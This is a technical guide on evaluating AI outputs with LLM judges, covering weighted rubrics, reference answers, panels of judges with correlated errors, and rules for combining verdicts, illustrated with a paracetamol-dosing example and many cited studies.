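Asked to rate this answer from 1 to 10, one judge might give it 7 and another 3, and the evaluator would not know why. Four criteria with weights make the reasons visible:

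| Criterion | Points if yes | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a correct single dose (500 mg to 1 g) | 3 | yes | yes |
| Tells the user to check whether other medicines contain paracetamol | 3 | no | no |
| Says when to see a doctor | 4 | yes | no |
| Could lead the user to take more than 4 g in 24 hours | −10 | no | yes |
| Total, out of 10 | | 7 | −7 |

The judges disagree on two criteria. Judge A is wrong on the last one, because 1 g every four hours adds up to 6 g a day, well above the 4 g limit. The third criterion is vague, so Judge A accepted "if you get worse" while Judge B expected specific symptoms. The evaluator can rewrite it as "names at least one warning sign, such as a stiff neck or trouble breathing", and both judges should then answer no. The average of the two totals is zero, which would hide the fact that one judge had spotted a possible overdose.

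The weights in this example follow the pattern of a Japanese study of medical chatbots by Ota, Saigusa and colleagues (2026), *Developing Evaluation Criteria and Comparing Automatic Evaluation Methods for Medical Conversational AI* (title translated). Six models answered ten medical questions and then graded all 60 answers, five times with each of three methods: a simple rating from 1 to 10, the same rating with detailed guidelines written by doctors, and weighted true-or-false criteria, also written by doctors, with −10 points for dangerous advice.

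The separate criteria gave the most consistent scores for individual answers. An answer's score typically varied by 8.5% of the overall spread of scores, compared with 9.5% for the guidelines and 12.9% for the simple rating. But the simple rating was slightly better at telling the six models apart, with a ratio of variation within models to variation between them of 0.070, against 0.076 for the other two methods. Ota and colleagues suggest that the simple rating's errors were more random and cancelled out in the averages. With only ten questions, the difference may be due to chance. A simple rating may be enough for ranking systems, but separate criteria should be used for decisions about single answers.

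Separate criteria also show where the systems or the rubric need work. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) divides each quality into yes-or-no questions, so an evaluator can trace a score to particular features of the text. In Ota and colleagues' study, judges varied widely on whether an answer had accurately and empathetically restated the user's situation, which suggests the criterion was too vague.

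A large penalty doesn't guarantee that a dangerous answer fails. Ota and colleagues' sample criteria for a question about breast cancer include three worth 5, 8 and 10 points. Counting only those three, an answer that met them all but also gave dangerous advice would lose 10 points and still score 13 out of 23. The evaluator should therefore treat dangerous advice as an automatic failure and report it separately.

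The judge can grade all the criteria in one call or each in a separate call. Separate calls prevent the verdict on one criterion from influencing the next, but they cost more. Three judges grading 1,000 outputs on four criteria would make 12,000 calls instead of 3,000. Using smaller models may offset some of the added cost. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) graded search results on each criterion separately, then combined the grades, and found this method as effective as existing ones even with smaller models.

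### Reference answers

A reference answer gives the judge facts that it may lack, which is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends one particularly for factual tasks. The 4 g limit in the paracetamol example likewise lets a judge check the answer even if it couldn't supply the limit itself.

References are less helpful when good answers can differ. A judge may mark down a correct answer because its method differs from the reference's, or pass a poor one because its conclusion matches. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), judges mark students' mathematics using both a reference answer and a rubric, but must still decide how much credit to give a solution that leaves out steps. For tasks like this, the evaluator should say in the prompt whether the reference is the only acceptable answer or one example of a good one. The evaluator can check whether the reference helps by running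 the judge with and without it on the human-labelled sample.

### Reasons before the verdict

Researchers differ on whether to ask the judge for reasons. In one of its prompts, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asks for a score from 0 to 100 and no explanation. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) asks in one of its prompts for a short explanation, followed by ratings from 1 to 9. A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so reasons written after the verdict can't change it. Many current models reason before they reply anyway, so asking for the explanation first may make less difference for them.

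The evidence on accuracy mostly favours asking judges to reason explicitly. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that doing so improved judging in pairwise comparisons, and step-by-step reasoning never lowered accuracy in Soumik's tests.

Detailed instructions seem to make judges less sensitive to small changes in the prompt, but the evidence that reasoning helps further is weaker. Choi and colleagues conclude that both help. In their results for dialogue, detailed instructions improved the consistency measure in most combinations of judge and criterion. For GPT-4o's ratings of naturalness, it improved from 0.28 to 0.10 with detailed instructions and to 0.01 when reasoning was added. But across all seven judges and five criteria, adding reasoning to the detailed instructions made the measure worse in 22 of 35 combinations, sometimes only slightly. GPT-4o-mini got worse on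 all five criteria.

Asking a single judge for its reasons before its verdict is still a sensible default, because the reasons help the evaluator find vague criteria and factual mistakes.

### When general advice makes a prompt worse

Adding sensible-sounding rules to a prompt can hurt a model's performance. Commey (2026) tested this in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* with two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models did ordinary tasks rather than judging, and a program checked their outputs.

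When Commey added a set of generic rules to the prompt, Qwen passed 22 of 30 data-extraction cases, up from 4. But on questions it had to answer from supplied sources, with citations, it passed 9 of 30, down from 26. The same rules improved Llama's results on those questions from 19 to 22. A fuller set of instructions raised Qwen's extraction score to 30 but lowered Llama's citation score to 16.

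Both models are old and weak by current standards, and Commey ran each case only once. A stronger judge may handle extra rules better, but the evaluator can't assume so. It is worth rerunning the labelled sample after every change to a judge's prompt and checking each task separately, because a gain on one task can hide a loss on another.

### Several criteria and several judges

An evaluator with several criteria and several judges has to decide which judge grades what. Giving each judge one criterion requires less grading, but if the scores on a criterion are low, the evaluator can't tell whether the outputs are poor or the judge is strict. If every judge grades every criterion, the evaluator can separate these two explanations.

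Jinji, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE*, use several models to compare answers in pairs on each of several criteria. MAPLE then estimates how important each criterion is and how reliable each judge is, and uses both estimates to combine the verdicts. A simplified version of such a calculation is:

support for X = sum of (judge's reliability × criterion's importance × verdict)

The verdict is +1 if the judge prefers X on that criterion and −1 if it prefers Y. Suppose three judges compare two essays on argument, with an importance of 0.75, and language, with 0.25:

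| Judge | Reliability | Better argument | Better language |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | X | Y |
| B | 0.3 | Y | Y |
| C | 0.2 | X | X |

Each essay has three of the six verdicts, so a simple count gives a tie. With the weights, argument contributes 0.75 × (0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.30, and language contributes 0.25 × (−0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2) = −0.15. The total is 0.15, so X wins.

Two of MAPLE's creators had worked on an earlier method that weighted only the criteria. In *AHP-Powered LLM Reasoning for Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Open-Ended Responses*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) had a model write the criteria and compare answers on each one. They then combined the results with the analytic hierarchy process, a decision-making method that derives weights by comparing criteria two at a time. If argument is three times as important as language, for example, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. MAPLE adds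 an estimate of each judge's reliability.

On an essay-scoring task, MAPLE agreed with human graders more closely than the baselines Jinji and colleagues tried. Because it combines several criteria, several judges and two sets of weights, an evaluator should check whether a plain average over the same judges and criteria does nearly as well. Some weights also express value judgements, such as how heavily to penalise dangerous medical advice, and the evaluator should decide these rather than leave them to a statistical method.

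### Consistent verdicts on the wrong question

A precise rubric can produce consistent verdicts even if it leaves out something important. Suppose the person with the fever also mentions having liver disease, which can make the usual dose of paracetamol unsafe. An answer would still score 10 out of 10 if it ignored this but gave the standard dose, the warning about other medicines and a list of warning signs. If every judge applied the rubric correctly, their agreement would make the score look trustworthy.

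Stability tests can't detect this problem, because a judge that gives the same wrong verdict under both wordings gets a perfect stability score, as in JudgeSense. The best judge's coherence ratings there matched the human label only 45.2% of the time, while always answering 4 would have matched 34.8%.

Choi and colleagues found a similar problem in judges of generated and edited images. The judges' marginal reliability was high, between 0.80 and 0.96, but their scores barely correlated with people's. The researchers call this a validity gap, meaning that the judges may not be measuring what people mean by quality. For text, the correlations were moderate, from 0.2 to 0.5, and judges often seemed to assess the same quality as people but use the scale differently. An evaluator can correct a difference in scale by converting the scores, but this won't fix a judge that measures the wrong quality.

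Doctors wrote Ota and colleagues' medical criteria, which is an advantage, but the researchers assumed, without testing, that this would make the scores match doctors' judgements. Scores from the weighted criteria and the simple rating had a correlation of 0.68, so the two methods often ranked answers differently. Without doctors' own grades, nobody knows which method came closer to their judgements.

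An evaluator can check a rubric for gaps by asking people for an overall verdict on a sample of outputs before showing them the criteria. The most informative outputs are those that score high on the rubric but get a poor verdict, or the reverse. If people keep rejecting high-scoring answers for the same reason, the rubric needs another criterion.

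## Choosing a panel when judges make the same mistakes

After testing several judges and settling the rubric, an evaluator still has to decide which judges to run and how many. A second judge can help only on outputs that the first gets wrong and the second gets right. The gain from a panel therefore depends on both how accurate each member is and how much their errors overlap.

### The original case for panels

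In April 2024, Verga and colleagues at the AI company Cohere proposed replacing one large judge with several small ones. Their panel in *Replacing Judges with Juries* consisted of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, each from a different company. On five sets of factual questions, the panel compared each answer with a reference answer and decided by majority vote. On a set of hard prompts from Chatbot Arena, it ranked chatbots by average score.

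The single judge in the comparison was GPT-4. At the prices of the time, the panel cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30, which made the panel seven to eight times cheaper. The table shows agreement with people, measured by kappa for the questions and by Kendall's tau for the chatbot ranking.

| Dataset | GPT-4 | Best member of the panel | Panel |
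|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA, one search | 0.830 | 0.873 (Haiku) | 0.867 |
| HotpotQA, several searches | not given | 0.886 (Command R) | 0.871 |
| Bamboogle | not given | 0.898 (Haiku) | 0.896 |
| Chatbot Arena (tau) | 0.667 | 0.730 (GPT-3.5) | 0.778 |

The panel beat GPT-4 in all four comparisons, but it beat its own best member on only three of the six datasets. Its largest lead was on Chatbot Arena, where it put 32 of 36 pairs of chatbots in the right order, compared with 30 for GPT-4 and about 31 for the panel's best member. These results are good evidence for replacing GPT-4 with something cheaper, but they only weakly support using three cheap judges instead of one.

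GPT-4's prompt was also part of the problem. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using outside knowledge instead of just comparing the answer with the reference. A prompt telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The same prompt made GPT-3.5 much worse and lowered the panel's kappa to 0.699, while Haiku alone reached 0.757.

### How many judges a panel is worth

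*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much a panel gains by combining judges from different companies. The nine judges came from seven model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets, in which every item already had labels from 100 people. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. A judge's label counted as wrong if it differed from the one most people chose. Kohli also used 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is the correct choice.

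The error correlation between two judges, φ, compares how often they are wrong together with how often chance would make them so. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂,

φ = (share of items both get wrong − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

Suppose two judges are each wrong on 30 of 100 items. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 9. If they are both wrong on 17, φ is (0.17 − 0.09) / 0.21, or 0.38. On MNLI, φ averaged 0.391 across Kohli's 36 pairs of judges.

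The effective number of judges follows from the variance of an average. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ² and every pair of judges has the same correlation φ. The average error of k judges then has variance

(kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ²) / k² = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

The average of n independent judges has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

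For nine judges and a φ of 0.391, this is 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/φ, which here is about 2.6. The table shows how quickly extra judges stop helping at three levels of correlation:

| Judges | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.391 | φ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.68 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.32 |
| 9 | 3.46 | 2.18 | 1.36 |
| No limit | 5.00 | 2.56 | 1.43 |

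The formula assumes that all pairs of judges are about equally correlated. Kohli got almost the same result (2.16) with a second method that doesn't need that assumption. The effective number measures how well the judges' errors cancel out, not how often the panel is right, so a panel of poor but independent judges would have a high one.

### What the overlap costs in accuracy

Condorcet's theorem predicts large gains from nine independent judges, so Kohli estimated how accurate this panel would have been if its members' errors were independent. Kohli first divided the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, then recorded how often each judge gave each label in each group when a given label was correct. A simulation drew each judge's vote separately from these records and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times for every item. The simulated judges made each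 kind of mistake as often as the real ones, but within a group their mistakes coincided only by chance.

| Dataset | Effective number | Simulated independent panel | Real panel | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 99.5% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The real panel fell short of the simulated one by 22.0, 14.0, 7.6 and 6.8 percentage points. Some of this shortfall exists because certain items are hard for every judge. Three groups can't fully account for that difficulty, because human disagreement is only a rough guide to what models find hard. With ten groups, difficulty explained more of the shortfall, but at least 66% of it remained on every dataset. The cause of shared errors matters little to an evaluator, because a majority vote doesn't remove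 them in either case.

The best single judge beat the panel on three datasets and nearly tied with it on the fourth. This can happen when the weaker judges make the same mistakes. In a hypothetical set of 100 outputs, judge A is wrong on 15, and judges B and C are each wrong on 25. B and C are both wrong on 18 of the outputs, so the majority is wrong on all 18, even when A is right. If A shares one further error with B and another with C, the majority is wrong on 20 outputs, five more than A alone.

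However, finding the best judge requires labels, and no judge was best on every dataset. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate on SNLI and RewardBench. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so an evaluator who had no labels and picked a judge at random would do 4.5 points worse than the panel on average.

This largely reconciles the two studies. Kohli says the 2024 study compared a panel with the average judge. It actually compared the panel with GPT-4, but the panel did beat the average of its members on all six datasets. In both studies, a panel was better than a typical member and often no better than the best one. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered little of what Kohli's panel had lost.

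Overlapping errors also make unanimous verdicts less reliable than they look. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and it was wrong on 9.1% of them. With independent errors, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Some of these errors are debatable, since 36 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong (not always with the same label) came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses fact-checking, where judges working without references can all miss the same false claim. It sends the riskier "accept" verdicts to a further check against evidence.

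### Why different companies are not enough

Evaluators often try to make errors independent by choosing judges from different companies. In Kohli's panel this helped very little on MNLI. The two OpenAI judges had an error correlation of 0.437 and the two Meta judges 0.435, while the average for judges from different families was 0.389. The three most similar pairs all crossed company lines:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.603
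- GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.588
- Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3, 0.564

The gap between same-family and cross-family pairs was 0.047 on MNLI and 0.109 on RewardBench. Both figures are rough because the panel had only two same-family pairs. Kohli also tried a panel of seven, using the most accurate judge from each family. Its effective number was 1.93, lower than the 2.09 for an average panel of seven, because the better judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

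A much larger study also found that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. It covered 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. On HELM, such pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face data, the average was 42%, compared with about 13%. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models should show some agreement above chance, but that agreement harms a majority vote just as much.

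Kim and colleagues then estimated which model characteristics were associated with this agreement. Having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture, which they could check only for the Hugging Face models, added 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when from different developers. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added about 5.5 points, and agreement rose further when both models were accurate.

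These models were answering questions, not grading outputs. To see how the overlap affects grading, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This overrated models weaker than the one that supplied the key, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct, and underrated stronger models, because their correct answers counted as wrong where the key was wrong. A panel of strong judges with similar errors would probably do the same.

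### Newer judges and other tasks

Kohli's judges are no longer current, and they were tested only on classifications and choices between two options. A follow-up with newer models, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 judges from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on the same three inference datasets. The effective number was 1.97 on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. Kohli's nine judges had done slightly better on all three. Solving the formula for the average error correlation gives 0.43–0.49 for the 32 judges, compared with 0.33–0.39 for the nine.

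Panels are worth somewhat more when the evaluator wants to know how opinion divides, not just which label most people would choose. The follow-up compared the share of judges choosing each label with the share among the 100 people. On the three datasets, the 32 judges came as close to the people's shares as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen human labels would. With an unlimited number of similar judges, the projected values were 2.4 to 4.0. When the task was to decide whether online comments are toxic, a different set of 32 judges was worth only about 1.5 human labels by this measure.

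*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides the best evidence on shared mistakes in grading against a rubric. It compares GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer, with no written reasoning. On all seven sets of outputs graded mainly on scales, the four judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, a collection of rated assistant replies, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and human labels.

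Jev made largely the same errors as the other judges despite its different design. Rao and Callison-Burch checked the other judges' verdicts on the criteria where Jev was most confidently wrong. They found that 96.0% of those verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the judges' errors were independent. The human labels may explain part of this agreement. On six of the seven sets, every judge gave lower average scores than the human graders did, perhaps because the human graders followed conventions that the rubric left out.

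*RoPoLL* (2026) reports correlations between the scores of 13 judges grading open-ended answers. The average correlation was 0.49 on two versions of HelpSteer and 0.71 on UltraFeedback, implying limits of about 2.0 and 1.4 effective judges. The true limits may be higher, because correlations between scores also include agreement that occurs when judges are right.

A panel can improve little on a single judge when the judges have a reference answer and are already accurate. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small models check answers to mathematics, science and general questions. They formed all ten possible panels of three from the five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, and the panel needed three times as many calls.

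### Asking one judge several times

The easiest panel to set up is one judge that grades every output several times, but this reduces only random error. In a July 2026 experiment, Yang, Hou and Yang sampled repeated verdicts from each judge at a temperature of 0.7 on the misleading pairs in LLMBar. The error correlation between repeats was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax judges. By the formula above, five verdicts from a judge with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04 independent ones. Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy was 46.3% with one verdict, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

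They could predict these small gains from the correlation. Their model gives each item its own probability q that the judge will be right about it, and draws q from a beta distribution:

q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the judge's overall accuracy, q is its probability of being right about a given item, and ρ is the correlation between repeats. When ρ is high, most values of q are close to 0 or 1, so the judge is almost always right about some items and almost always wrong about others. The predicted accuracy of a majority of three is the average of 3q² − 2q³. A judge that is right 70% of the time would reach 78.4% with three independent verdicts, but only 70.5% if ρ is 0.68. On LLMBar, predictions that accounted for this correlation were typically off by 0.8 percentage points, while those that assumed independence were off by 7.8. Panels of different models also did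 worse than independence would predict.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) found a similar limit for judges predicting the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. Sixteen votes were worth between 1.9 and 2.6 independent ones. Two judges with different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than either agreed with the real results.

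Changing the prompt or temperature didn't make errors more independent either. When Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels or raised the temperature, the effective number on MNLI stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking all nine judges to reason step by step made them more alike, although a single judge's reasons can be useful. The effective number fell to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

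### Choosing judges that complement one another

If judges' errors were independent, the best panel of five would be the five most accurate judges. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove this for yes-or-no questions in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* and show why it fails when errors overlap. A less accurate judge can then improve the panel more than a better one that repeats its existing mistakes. Their method starts with the most informative model, then repeatedly adds the one whose answers add the most information about the correct label, given the answers of the models already chosen. On two sets of exam-style questions and one of film reviews, this method did better than picking the most accurate models for the same number of calls.

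They also calculate the error that no number of judges can remove. If every judge has an error rate e below one half, the lowest possible error rate is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The correlation ρ here belongs to a hidden score that determines whether a judge gets an item right, and it is higher than the φ that an evaluator would measure from the errors themselves. With an error rate of 20% and a ρ of 0.5, even an unlimited panel would be wrong 11.7% of the time.

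*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* tested every possible panel of five and of seven judges on four datasets. The most accurate individual judges never formed the most accurate panel. Replacing one or two of them with judges ranked 11th or lower could raise accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. These gains are probably overestimates, because the study picked the best of thousands of panels using the same 1,000 items on which it measured the improvement. Kohli's results suggest that removing a judge can help too. Leaving out one judge raised accuracy on MNLI in six of nine cases, by as much as 1.3 points when that judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

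An evaluator can also choose a different panel for each output. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, built such a system from ten judges. It works in four steps:

1. A program measures features of the source text and the output, such as length, readability and topic.
2. For each judge, a model trained on human labels uses these features to predict the probability that the judge's score will be close to a person's.
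3. The system picks the judges with the highest probabilities.
4. It averages their scores, weighted by those probabilities.

If three judges have predicted probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Because the predictions depend only on the texts, the system can choose the judges before paying for any verdicts.

One test was whether answers were faithful to retrieved documents. The system reached a Kendall's tau of 0.68 with human scores, compared with 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for the plain average of all ten judges. Fixed weights learned from the same kind of labels reached 0.65, so most of the improvement over the plain average came from learning which judges to trust in general, and less came from changing the panel for each output. Li and colleagues examined two tasks more closely and found that panels of about five to eight judges did best.

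What the method learned carried over only partly to new subject areas, so a new task may need new labels. It also predicts each judge's reliability separately, so it can still choose several judges that make the same mistake.

### Deciding whether another judge is worth its cost

An evaluator with a labelled sample can decide as follows:

1. Start with the most accurate single judge and set aside half of the labelled items for the final test. Kohli's estimate of the effective number settled after about 200 to 300 items, which is a reasonable minimum for measuring overlap. Detecting a small gain in accuracy takes more.
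2. Run the candidate on the other half and calculate its error correlation with each current judge. If φ is 0.7, two judges are worth only 1.18, so the candidate needs to be clearly more accurate to justify its place.
3. Count how many of the panel's wrong verdicts the candidate would correct and how many right ones it would spoil. One extra judge creates ties in an odd-numbered panel that votes pass or fail, so try it as a replacement for each member, or add two judges together.
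4. Compare the new panel with the best single judge, and with that judge under a better prompt. Beating the old panel isn't enough if one judge does better than both.
5. Repeat the comparison on the items set aside. Suppose the new panel corrects 14 verdicts out of 400 and spoils 6. That is a gain of two percentage points, but McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the evaluator should label more items before relying on it.
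6. Work out the cost of each correction. If the extra judging costs one cent per output, 10,000 outputs cost $100. A gain of two points corrects a net 200 verdicts, at 50 cents each, while a gain of 0.1 points corrects 10, at $10 each. Suppose a person charges $2 to check an output, and the panel is wrong on a third of the outputs that divide it. Human checks of those outputs then cost $6 per correction, so the extra judging is worth buying in the first case but not in the second.

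Without labels, an evaluator can't identify the best judge or measure how much the judges' errors overlap. In that case, using three judges from different developers is a reasonable hedge against picking a poor one, but Kohli's figures give little reason to use more than five.

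## Combining verdicts by fixed rules

The simplest rules for combining verdicts, such as the mean and the majority vote, are fixed. They treat every judge alike, unlike methods that learn a weight for each judge. Fixed rules differ in how much a judge that disagrees with the rest can change the result.

### Five scores under seven rules

Suppose five judges score an answer 8, 8, 7, 8 and 1 out of 10, and the pass mark is 7.

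| Rule | Result | Verdict | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.4 | fail | random errors on both sides of the right score |
| Median (the middle score) | 8 | pass | a few scores that are far off |
| Trimmed mean (drop the highest and lowest, average the rest) | 7.7 | pass | a few scores that are far off |
| Majority | 4 of 5 pass it | pass | a few wrong votes |
| Minimum | 1 | fail | faults that most judges miss |
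| Unanimity required to pass | 1 of 5 fails it | fail | faults that most judges miss |
| Unanimity required to fail | 4 of 5 pass it | pass | false alarms |

Some of these rules are equivalent to each other. Requiring the minimum score to reach the pass mark is the same as requiring every judge to pass the output. With an odd number of judges, requiring the median score to reach it is the same as requiring a majority to pass the output.

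Which verdict is right depends on why the last judge gave a 1. If it misread the answer, the median is a better summary than the mean. If it alone noticed a dangerous dose, as Judge B did in the paracetamol example, the minimum is right and the median hides the problem. You can't tell which happened from the scores alone, so the judges' reasons are worth reading when one score is far from the others.

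The mean works well when some judges are strict and others lenient. Such differences can be large. As judges in the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of the items and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7%. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that groups of three different models, whose other settings could also differ, had 37.0% less bias than single judges when grading sentiment and 34.6% less when grading toxicity.

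Microsoft's *Grader* documents a tool that runs panels of judges and can combine their verdicts by mean (the default), median, minimum or majority. It recommends the median when one judge may be far off, and the minimum when any single judge should be able to fail an output.

### Ties, refusals and unreadable answers

A pass-or-fail vote can tie when the number of judges is even. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, removing any one of the three judges left the other two disagreeing on at least 11.1% of verdicts. Microsoft's tool settles a tie by comparing the mean score with the pass mark. If the pass mark is 0.5, scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 produce a tie, but their mean is 0.55, so the output passes. In a safety evaluation, failing the output or sending it to a person would be more cautious.

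Some software wrongly records a refusal or an unreadable reply as a score of zero. If the 1 in the example above stood for a refusal, the mean of the four real scores would be 7.75 and the answer would pass. The evaluator should ask the judge again and, if that fails, exclude the judge and record that its verdict is missing. Microsoft's tool excludes failed judges and treats the panel as failed only if every judge fails. A single judge can then decide the result, so the evaluator should also set a minimum number of valid verdicts. The evaluator should count refusals separately for each system, because judges may refuse most often on the most harmful outputs.

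Missing votes can badly distort a majority vote. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students and then judge one another's feedback as valid or invalid. The software couldn't use 9.7% of the verdicts. Feedback needed eight "valid" votes out of 14, so a missing vote counted against it. The rule would reject feedback that seven judges called valid and three called invalid if the other four verdicts were unusable.

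For the six models whose feedback people had also labelled, the panel's estimate of the share of valid feedback was wrong by up to 14.8 percentage points. Jain and colleagues then recovered many of the missing verdicts, for instance by treating "incorrect" as "invalid". This cut the share of missing verdicts to 3.5% and the largest error to 4.8 points.

### When a judge fails outright

*RoPoLL* examines panels in which a judge sometimes returns a score that has nothing to do with the output. In its model, judge i normally returns the true score plus a random error that averages zero. With probability αᵢ it fails, and its score can then be anything. If μᵢ is the judge's average score when it fails, the mean of N judges has

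bias = (1/N) × Σ αᵢ × (μᵢ − true score)

Suppose a panel averages the scores of five judges, the true score is 8, and one judge fails 10% of the time. If that judge returns a 1 whenever it fails, the bias is 0.1 × (−7) / 5, or −0.14. If it returns a million, the bias is about 20,000. Adding judges reduces the bias, but a larger false score can always cancel that reduction, so the bias has no limit at any panel size.

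This result holds only if judges can give scores outside the scale. If the software rejects such scores, one failed judge in five can move the mean by at most 1.8 points on a scale from 1 to 10, which is still enough to change many verdicts.

*RoPoLL* replaces the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. With one score per output this is the ordinary median. With several criteria, each judge's scores form a point in space, and the calculation runs as follows:

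1. Start from the mean of the judges' points.
2. Weight each judge by 1 divided by its distance from the current estimate.
3. Take the weighted average as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops moving.

Suppose an output deserves 2.5 on each of two criteria, on a scale from 0 to 5. Two judges give it (2, 2) and (3, 3), and a third fails and gives (0, 5).

| Rule | First criterion | Second criterion | Distance from the right scores |
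|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.18 |
| Median of each criterion | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.71 |
| Geometric median | 2.21 | 2.79 | 0.41 |

The geometric median is closest because it treats the failed judge's two scores as one distant point.

It also comes with a guarantee. If a share α of the judges fail and the rest are within a distance r of the right scores, the geometric median is within

r × (1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

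of them. That is 1.03r when one judge in five fails and 1.34r when two do. The limit grows without bound as α approaches one half. A panel of three can therefore withstand one failure but not two.

To test the method, *RoPoLL* formed panels of three from its 13 judges and replaced up to half of their scores with false ones. The results depended on the kind of failure:

- **Random extremes.** Each criterion received the lowest or highest score at random. With 30% of the scores replaced on HelpSteer2, a panel of small judges had a typical error of 1.18 points with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. A single judge with 675 billion parameters, subject to the same failures, had an error of 1.55.
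- **Scores far outside the scale.** With 40% replaced, the error was 4,951 for the mean and 9.2 for the geometric median. An error of 9.2 is useless on a scale from 0 to 4, and a range check would have caught most of these scores anyway.
- **Zeros or reversed scores.** The two rules differed by at most about 0.3 points.
- **No added failures.** The geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, and typically 0.9% higher.

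Taking the median of each criterion worked as well as the geometric median except on the random extremes, so the ordinary median is enough for most evaluators. The failure rates in the experiment were also much higher than the natural rates. Unreadable replies averaged 0.6% on HelpSteer2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer3, although the smallest judge reached 33% on HelpSteer3. Software can detect an unreadable reply, so robust rules are most useful against failures that look like ordinary scores.

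No such rule helps when most of the judges share a fault. If confident writing fools four judges into giving 8, 8, 7 and 8, and the fifth correctly gives a 1, the median is still 8. Magistral Small, Gemma 4B and Nemotron 9B all scored helpfulness on UltraFeedback about half a point or more above the reference labels. Their mean score would be 0.56 points too high, and the median would be little better. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same wrong label, every rule in the table above would have returned that label.

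### Requiring unanimity before flagging a failure

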